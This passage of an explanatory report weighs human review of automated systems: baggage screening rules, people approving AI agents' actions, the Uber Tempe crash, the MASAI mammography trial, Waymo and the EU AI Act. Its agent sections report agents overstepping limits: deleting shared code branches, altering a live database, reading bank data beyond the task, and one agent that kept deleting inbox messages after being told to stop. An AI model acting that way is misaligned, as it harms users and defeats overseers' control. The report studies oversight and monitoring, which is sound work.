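The legal position in Britain is less clear. Britain kept the EU's aviation security regulation when it left the EU. The 2016 version of that regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), allowed "auto clear software" to analyse an image in place of a screener. But an airport also needs suitable equipment, and the Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013), last updated in June 2026, has categories for detecting explosives and liquids in cabin baggage but none for software that finds guns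 and knives. The list doesn't show whether there has been a trial, and an explosives detector alone would be a poor basis for alarm-only viewing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which has applied since April 2023, allows software that detects prohibited items to analyse images in place of a screener, if the airport also uses an explosives detection system. A screener must still view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. If screeners viewed only the images that set off an explosives detector, the worst weakness would be missed guns and knives. The added software can raise an alarm for those too.

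If the software finds a prohibited item, the regulation requires someone to resolve the alarm to the screener's satisfaction. Alarms from explosives detection systems generally require another method of screening, which the experiments broadly support. Airports that installed their system before 1 July 2023 and use it without prohibited-item software may still let screeners resolve these alarms themselves, but the bag must be screened again if it is unclear what the object is.

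Suitable software has only recently gained European certification. The European Civil Aviation Conference, which tests security equipment, listed two entries for prohibited-item detection on 28 July 2026 (ECAC (2026)). They were SeeTrue's software for two related CT scanners, notified in January, and Smiths Detection's software, notified in April. Bielby (2026) reports that the approval of the Smiths software covers alarm-only viewing and that the Netherlands and Germany had already given national approvals. SeeTrue also advertises its system for alarm-only viewing.

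Certification shows that airports can buy software that meets the standard, but not how many airports have stopped showing screeners every image. Both entries meet Standard 1, one of three performance standards in the regulation, but the Commission set the detailed requirements in a separate decision. Without the required hit rate, the public cannot calculate how many weapons the software may miss in bags that no screener sees.

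## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to run programs, change files or send messages. The user sets a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the agent chooses the steps. People who supervise agents have to judge single steps in a longer task, whereas a baggage screener judges one image at a time, and each image contains everything the scanner recorded about the bag.

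Before taking certain actions, an AI agent usually has to show the user a command or a proposed change and wait for the user to approve or refuse it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files. The user is usually the person who wanted the work done, so reading each request delays their own task.

### Old problems and new ones

People who approve agents' actions face some of the same difficulties as screeners and pilots. Harmful requests are rare, so people easily miss them, and growing trust in an agent that does good work can turn into complacency. Yet harmful actions do occur, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change a database in live use.

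Approving an agent's actions also brings new difficulties. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the request may not contain the information the operator needs. Deleting a folder is harmless if it holds temporary files, but it destroys a customer's records if an earlier step moved the only copy there. To tell the difference, the operator has to know what the agent did twenty steps ago. There may also be no clear right answer, unlike when a screener checks a bag for a knife. For example, whether an agent should buy travel insurance while booking a trip depends on what its user would have wanted.

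Agents can also produce more than anyone has time to read. Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents that run at the same time. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that people could not really see what these other agents were doing. Reading everything may be impractical even when a machine's work comes in short, separate pieces. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

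### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that users accept 93% of the tool's permission prompts, but it does not say which users or what period the figure covers. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of poor oversight. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are harmful. An operator who made no mistakes would approve 99.5%, so one who approved 93% would be refusing too many. People also refuse harmless actions because they want the work done another way. The 93% approval rate does not show how many harmful requests the operator caught, because the 70 refusals could include all 5 or none.

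Many people who approve agents' actions admit that they don't read the requests closely. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges, which is a sensible way to use limited time. These are self-reports from people the researchers reached through contacts and social media, and respondents may well have overstated their care.

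An experiment can measure how often people approve actions they should refuse, because the researcher decides which requests go too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 6% of the required actions and approved 40% of the overreach.

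Overall, this group approved about 73% of requests, a far smaller share than Claude Code's users did, but still allowed 40% of the actions that nobody had asked for. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, which the task did not require but a traveller might welcome. The 40% is a poor guide to what people would approve in their own accounts, because unrequested actions were very common here, at 39% of all actions, and no real money or messages were at risk.

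### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of usage data, again self-reported. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

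Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step can refuse an action and has little need to interrupt. The company also suggests that some users may have taken time to change Claude Code's default setting, which requires approvals, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it.

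Anthropic had its own model classify 500,000 of the interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A correction could have prevented harm, but the categories do not distinguish stopping a harmful deletion from fixing a badly named variable, so the interruptions do not show that users were catching dangerous actions.

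Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If these estimates are right, people are less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to spot. But the estimates came from the company's model, which sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

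### Work that looks right

Many operators let the agent finish and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic test fail in two, and had a silent fault that the test did not detect in two. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

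One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers had results for 71 tasks with a silent fault, and the table shows how far participants got in them.

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
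| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to what the task required | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. The largest drop came between the first two steps. People nearly always checked something, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. Telling people to be more careful might just produce more of these checks.

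Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent fault in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 6 where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a failed test, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

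The agent's code was faulty in two thirds of the tasks, so rarity cannot explain these misses. Participants missed silent faults mainly because they did not work out what to test. With a better agent, they would also have less reason to look for faults. The 39% success rate is not an estimate of how well programmers check agents at work, because the tasks were short, little depended on them, and the rate varied from 8% for one fault to 75% for another.

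### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point, that unused skills deteriorate, to the attention, critical judgement and task knowledge an operator needs to catch an agent's errors.

Developers often train models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder.

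The paper contains no new measurements, and much of its argument rests on older automation research and studies of people using AI for other purposes. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that study did not test supervision or count missed errors. The evidence about agents themselves comes mostly from developers' own reports, for example that they feel distant from code they must review. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility.

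In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent faults and beginners resolved 17%, so a loss of programming skill would probably lower the share of faults people catch. Participants with more experience of AI agents did neither better nor worse than the rest, which gives no sign that using agents erodes skill. But 36 people are too few to rule it out, and those who use agents most may have started with more skill. A proper test would follow the same people over months and compare how many planted faults they found at the beginning and the end.

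Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. This difference shows that the new job is harder, but not that people will fail to adapt to it. People probably lose some skill when they stop practising, as the comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots suggests, but how much agent users lose, and how fast, is unknown.

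### Asking about fewer actions

An agent can take up less of a person's attention by asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask about 8 of them. But a reversible change still does damage if nobody notices it in time. Some actions are also hard to classify. For example, reading private messages doesn't alter them, but their disclosure to the agent's provider can't be undone.

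*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired, and reports that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe. The model used scored actions and an assumed pattern of fatigue, with no human reviewers, so it shows only what could happen.

In Yan's experiment, people tried ways of reducing the number of approval prompts. A second group saw only the requests that a model had not already allowed. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or choose to be asked.

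| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. People who set rules chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, and then usually said yes. Strict participants had already forbidden some actions, which may have left more permissive participants to answer the prompts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because more overreach went ahead among people who set rules even when the forbidden actions are counted as blocked. Choosing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

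The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. That group did worse than the filter group, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The task also involved only 18 actions over about ten minutes, so it cannot show whether fewer prompts help someone who would otherwise answer hundreds in a week.

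### Filters before the person

The filter in Yan's experiment showed participants all seven overreach actions and three that the tasks required. Overreach made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for the group without a filter, who saw every action. Participants with the filter approved 46% of the overreach actions. The difference in approval rates between the two groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a higher share of bad requests made people stricter.

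Claude Code's auto mode mostly replaces the person with a second model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and decides whether the user authorised that action. If the second model blocks the action, the agent tries another approach. The user hears about blocks only after three in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic tested this filter on records of past actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few of these actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out any that nobody noticed.

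Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 of them go too far. At these rates, the filter would stop about 17 of the 20, miss 3, and block about 40 harmless actions. An operator reviewing all 10,000 would have to catch more than 83% of the 20 to do better. Anthropic's test included no human reviewers for comparison. The company acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends it mainly to people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

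### Watching and interrupting

An operator can also let the agent run and stop it when necessary, as 69% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they did. Developers can make operators watch the agent where the risk is greatest. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, to ask before actions with real consequences and to decline some high-risk tasks.

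Experiments in which people supervised AI agents have had mixed results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent that used websites with manipulative designs. Supervision made them less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but they concentrated on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page. Thirteen of them said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. *Task-State Governance* (2026) replayed the same agent errors under two different interfaces. Participants had intervened successfully in 18 of 35 scored tests with each interface by the end of the trial, so neither made intervening easier overall.

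Watching an agent is useful only if the supervisor can intervene in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Supervisors therefore need a way to halt an agent that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

### Testing the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the operator catches them. An employer could then respond to misses with a break, a change of task or more training. These tests would measure the share of planted errors that operators catch, which approval rates don't show. Baggage checkpoints use fictional weapons for the same purpose. When testing permission requests, the software would have to block the planted action even if the operator approved it. Mitchell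 and colleagues warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge staff.

They propose the method without testing it. The closest evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who planted all the faults and showed participants their results halfway through. Participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first half and 51% in the second, and their checks became more relevant. Learning that they had missed faults may have helped, but practice may have helped too, and the experiment can't separate the two because it had no group without feedback.

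Measuring one person's catch rate with planted errors would also take a long time. If an operator reviews 50 requests a day and one in a hundred is planted, it would take 200 working days for them to see 100 planted errors. Planting one in ten would cut this to 20 days, but bad requests would then be common enough to make the operator more alert than usual.

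## What removing human review saves and what it costs

An employer has to decide whether review is worth paying for even when it cannot measure precisely what share of errors a reviewer catches. Comparing expected costs shows what the decision depends on and why a more reliable machine weakens the case for review without always eliminating it.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose a person checks every case that a machine has passed. Reviewing a case prevents an expected loss of p × m × h × L, where p is the prevalence of the event, m is the share of events the machine misses, h is the share of those the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from one missed event.

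Each review costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. The reviewer also raises false alarms at a rate f, and each of them costs k. Review pays when

p × m × h × L > c + f × k.

Because people and machines often miss the same cases, a reviewer's overall hit rate is usually too high to use for h.

The table applies the rule to two machines that each make a million decisions. The event occurs once in 10,000 cases, a review costs £0.10, and false alarms cost nothing for now. All the figures are invented.

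| | Older machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 100 |
| Machine's miss rate | 5% | 1% |
| Events the machine misses | 5 | 1 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Events the reviewer catches | 3 | 0.3 |
| Events that get past both | 2 | 0.7 |
| Cost of reviewing every case | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Loss per event at which review breaks even | about £33,000 | about £333,000 |

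Reviewers catch a smaller share of the events that the better machine misses because those few events are probably hard for people to spot too, and because a reviewer who almost never finds anything has less reason to look closely.

The better machine without review lets through one event, while the older machine with a reviewer lets through two. An employer who buys the better machine and drops the review therefore improves safety and saves £100,000. Requiring a person to check every decision would be harmful here if paying the reviewers kept the employer from buying the better machine.

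Even with the better machine, dropping the review raises the number of events that get through from 0.7 to 1, an increase of more than 40%. If each missed event costs £1 million, the review prevents £300,000 of losses for £100,000 and is worth keeping. If each costs £50,000, it prevents only £15,000. When a manager changes the machine and removes the reviewers at the same time, the machine's improvement hides the effect of losing the reviewers. Misses fall from two to one, and the manager may conclude that the reviewers were contributing nothing.

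False alarms can change whether review is worth the money. If the reviewer wrongly stops 1% of cases and each mistake costs £20, the false alarms cost £200,000, twice as much as the reviewing. Reviewing the better machine then breaks even only if each event causes a loss of £1 million.

An employer can also apply the rule to part of the caseload. Suppose half of the better machine's misses are among the 5% of cases where its confidence was lowest. Reviewing only those cases costs £5,000 and catches 0.15 events at the same catch rate, so it breaks even at about £33,000 per event, the same as full review of the older machine. This works only if the machine's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Reviewers also need to see cases that the machine would otherwise have passed, which screeners do not see with alarm-only viewing.

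### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats prevalence as fixed, but more people may try to get through when a check is removed. If impostors tried an eGate twice as often once the officers had gone, the better machine would let through two of them per million travellers instead of one. With the officers in place, 0.7 per million got through, so the review would have prevented 1.3 successful attempts and broken even at about £77,000. Deterrence depends on what impostors believe about the officers, so even officers who rarely catch anyone may have some effect. That effect would probably be weak where travellers can see that one roving officer has 30 gates to cover. Deterrence is irrelevant in breast screening, because the number of radiologists does not affect how many women have cancer.

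An average miss rate also hides failures that hit many cases at once. A machine that misses one event in a hundred all year has the same miss rate as one that misses every event for three and a half days after a faulty update and none for the rest of the year. A reviewer who catches a single event during those days may realise that the machine has broken and prevent all the later misses. If one case in 10,000 is an event and the reviewer catches 30% of them, the first catch would come after about 33,000 cases on average. That would take less than an hour at a million cases a day, but 12 days at a million a year, by which time the failure would be over. The first catch might come sooner, because a machine that misses everything also misses the events that are easy to spot.

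Some events fall outside the machine's task, so its miss rate for them is 100%. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 is travelling under coercion, and an officer recognises one in ten of these travellers. The officer finds one per million travellers, more than three times the 0.3 impostors in the example. An employer who counts only the errors the machine was built to avoid would leave out such cases. To include them, the employer can calculate p × m × h × L separately for each kind of event and add the results.

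The people who pay for a review are often not the ones who suffer the loss. If a missed event costs its victim £1 million but costs the company only £100,000 in compensation, the company saves money by dropping review of the better machine, although the public loses more than the company gains. The opposite can happen with false alarms, since an airport that does not pay for passengers' time may review too much. Where trained reviewers are scarce, the cost of a review is the value of the other work they could have done, rather than their wage.

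### How much a clean record proves

To use the rule, an employer needs an estimate of the machine's miss rate, but often has only a record with no known failures. If each case fails independently with probability r, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n cases without a failure, the employer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

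To support a claim that a machine misses no more than one event per million cases, the employer would need three million cases with no misses. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, those cases would contain about 300 events. A machine that misses exactly one event per million cases would have only a 5% chance of missing none in three million, so in practice a machine has to be much better than the claim to pass this test.

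The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed every miss. If people notice only one miss in ten, three million cases without a known miss show only that the miss rate is below about ten per million. If nobody knows what share of misses people notice, we can't use the record to put a useful upper limit on the rate.

Removing human review can make failures harder to detect, because the reviewer may have been the person most likely to notice them. A manager who withdraws the officers from some eGates for six months and hears of no impostors has learned almost nothing about how many got through. The record may even show fewer impostors than before, because no officer was there to catch them. The same trial would be much more informative for a machine whose failures are obvious, such as a car that crashes.

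Old records also become less useful when the machine or its setting changes. A software update or a move to an airport with different passengers may introduce a failure that none of the earlier three million cases could have revealed.

### One test operator instead of two

Uber cut the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one about five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the decision in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

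Until autumn 2017, one operator sat in the driver's seat of each Uber test car, watching the road and ready to take over. Another sat beside the driver and used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who recorded events on a tablet. The company told investigators that the tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars.

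On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off while the car drove itself. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

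The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she spent nearly a third of this trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the car hit the pedestrian. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time.

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away a safeguard. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, and would have reminded the driver of her duties. The reminder may have mattered more, because the second operator had a laptop to attend to and could also have missed the pedestrian, whereas few people would stream a television show next to a colleague whom the company encouraged to report violations. If so, when Uber removed the second operator, it probably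 also made the remaining one less likely to notice hazards.

No figures show how much difference a colleague made, because the investigators did not compare how often operators failed to intervene with and without one. Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but cars had two operators for part of that period and one for the rest. Supervisors also rarely watched the in-car videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the 18 cases do not show how often operators broke the rule under either arrangement.

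The machine was also still under development, and Uber expected it to fail. Because the miss rate was high and a miss could kill someone, review had a large expected benefit even if the operator caught only some failures. Uber benefited from running more cars, while pedestrians and other road users bore much of the risk.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car. If the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. Uber had also changed the software, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. With all these changes, no one could tell from a better safety record how much the second operator had contributed.

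### Breast screening with fewer readings

The best evidence that people can do less checking without harm comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI.

In the AI-supported reading that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to display the marks only at the end of their reading.

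The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported this outcome after the follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
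| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

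Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of misses. According to estimates that ecancer cites, radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of them on the previous mammogram. The others were not yet visible or grew later. If that range applies here, about 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group were avoidable misses, too few to compare the two methods precisely.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, and the AI did not increase detection of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the mildest form. But some of the other additional cancers might never have caused harm, and missing one of these is much less serious than missing an aggressive tumour. Results from the next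 screening round should help show how much the earlier detection achieved.

Because the trial compared two complete ways of reading mammograms, it does not show how many cancers the second radiologist used to catch, or how many of the AI's misses the remaining one caught. The software also changed how the remaining radiologist worked. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know the risk score so that they would look harder at examinations where cancer was common and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare. This deliberately used people's tendency to adjust to prevalence, and it may have made up for some of the second radiologist's contribution.

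An analysis now under way may separate these effects. Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same software on the mammograms of women in the double-reading group. The team can then compare how well radiologists found cancers with and without AI support in low-scoring and high-scoring examinations. The low-scoring cancers matter most for estimating a catch rate because the software alone would have missed them.

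Better software may not reduce the number of cancers that both radiologists and the software miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* uses Norwegian screening data to compare the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The improvement was therefore among cancers that radiologists had already found. Many interval cancers may have been invisible at the time of screening, so the lack of improvement among them is not necessarily a fault in the software.

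Radiologists in MASAI also rejected many of the software's alarms, a benefit that the rule for reviewing passed cases does not count. The software flagged about 1.2% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Automatically recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, AI reading alone missed the fewest cancers but produced 4,097 false positives, and AI-assisted reading had the best balance of costs and benefits.

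At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so the results support removing one radiologist from most cases but not removing both. Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The 16 radiologists in the trial were mostly experienced and used one AI system with one make of mammography machine, so regions with other equipment or less experienced staff should check their own results.

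### Taxis without a driver

Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat, although the software can refer unclear situations to remote staff. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same areas over the same period. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault.

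By the end of June 2026, the total had reached about 271 million miles. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. With so few actual crashes, the size of the reduction is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 85 to 99%, if the human benchmark is right. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement.

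The reduction varies by crash type. In an analysis of 56.7 million miles for a journal paper, Waymo found 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines only the mix of crash types among driverless cars, so its method does not require mileage data. Its results agree with Waymo's on the types where Waymo's crash rate fell most, but they cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

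Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on Waymo's own crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

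Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the comparison with human drivers. They do not report every minor crash, so researchers estimate how many are missing from the records. Serious crashes are less likely to be missing. Waymo also publishes most of the data about itself, and Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

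The results are good evidence that Waymo's software, on the streets where the company uses it, crashes less than people do. They do not show whether having a person supervise the same software would reduce crashes further. That person might prevent some of the remaining crashes, or might cause others by taking over when the car was already responding correctly. Similarly, in the invented example, showing that the better machine beats the older arrangement would not show whether the better machine still needs a reviewer.

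Comparing driverless cars with supervised ones in the same city would come closer to an answer. Chen and Shladover included both in a 2024 comparison of crash rates in San Francisco. But companies usually remove the driver when they think the software is ready, so the supervised cars may be running worse software or driving on harder streets. A clean test would run the same software version on the same routes with and without a supervisor, but serious crashes are now so rare that the cars would have to drive an enormous distance. At a rate of three crashes in 271 million miles, a supervisor who prevented half of them would prevent about one every 180 million miles.

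Supervising 180 million miles of driving at an average of 15 miles an hour would take 12 million hours. At £15 an hour, preventing one serious crash this way would cost £180 million. This figure doesn't account for minor crashes or the possibility of a sudden failure across the whole fleet, but preventing those would have to be worth a great deal to justify the expense. Uber's test car was at the opposite extreme, because its software frequently needed help.

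### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act limits employers' freedom to remove human review. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that affect people's safety or rights, such as some used in hiring, policing and border control. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

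Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is not working properly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that the system be provided in a way that helps people remain aware of it. Awareness is a modest aim, given that students in face-matching experiments followed wrong labels even after researchers told them that some were wrong. The article sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, so a provider can supply clear instructions and a stop button without showing that people find the system's errors.

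Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The second check probably adds less than the first, because both people compare the same similar-looking faces and know the system has proposed a match.

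This check protects people whom the system wrongly identifies by reducing its false alarms. It doesn't reduce misses, because when the system fails to identify someone, the two reviewers have no match to check.

The Act also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement does not cover ordinary eGates anyway, because they only verify that a traveller is the person in the passport. It is less clear whether it covers gates that search a database of faces, and an authority that wanted to run such gates quickly would have a strong reason to seek the exemption. British gates are not subject to the Act.

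Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, there will be little evidence of how companies comply with Article 14 or whether it improves catch rates.

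### Whether required review only shifts blame

A law that requires human review may give an organisation someone to blame without making its decisions safer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares operators with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, she argues, a person who had little control over it can get the blame, which protects the system's makers and its reputation. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

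In the Tempe crash, a common example, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. Visual Expert criticises these findings for focusing on the operator after the investigators had found so much wrong with the company. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

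The operator arguably deserved some blame, because she broke a rule she knew about and an attentive person could probably have prevented the death. Someone can be responsible for watching television at work even if their company put them in a job that encourages inattention. The investigators also made recommendations to Uber, the federal road safety agency and Arizona, all of which could change the conditions of testing. The case is better evidence that blame can be divided unevenly than that the operator deserved none.

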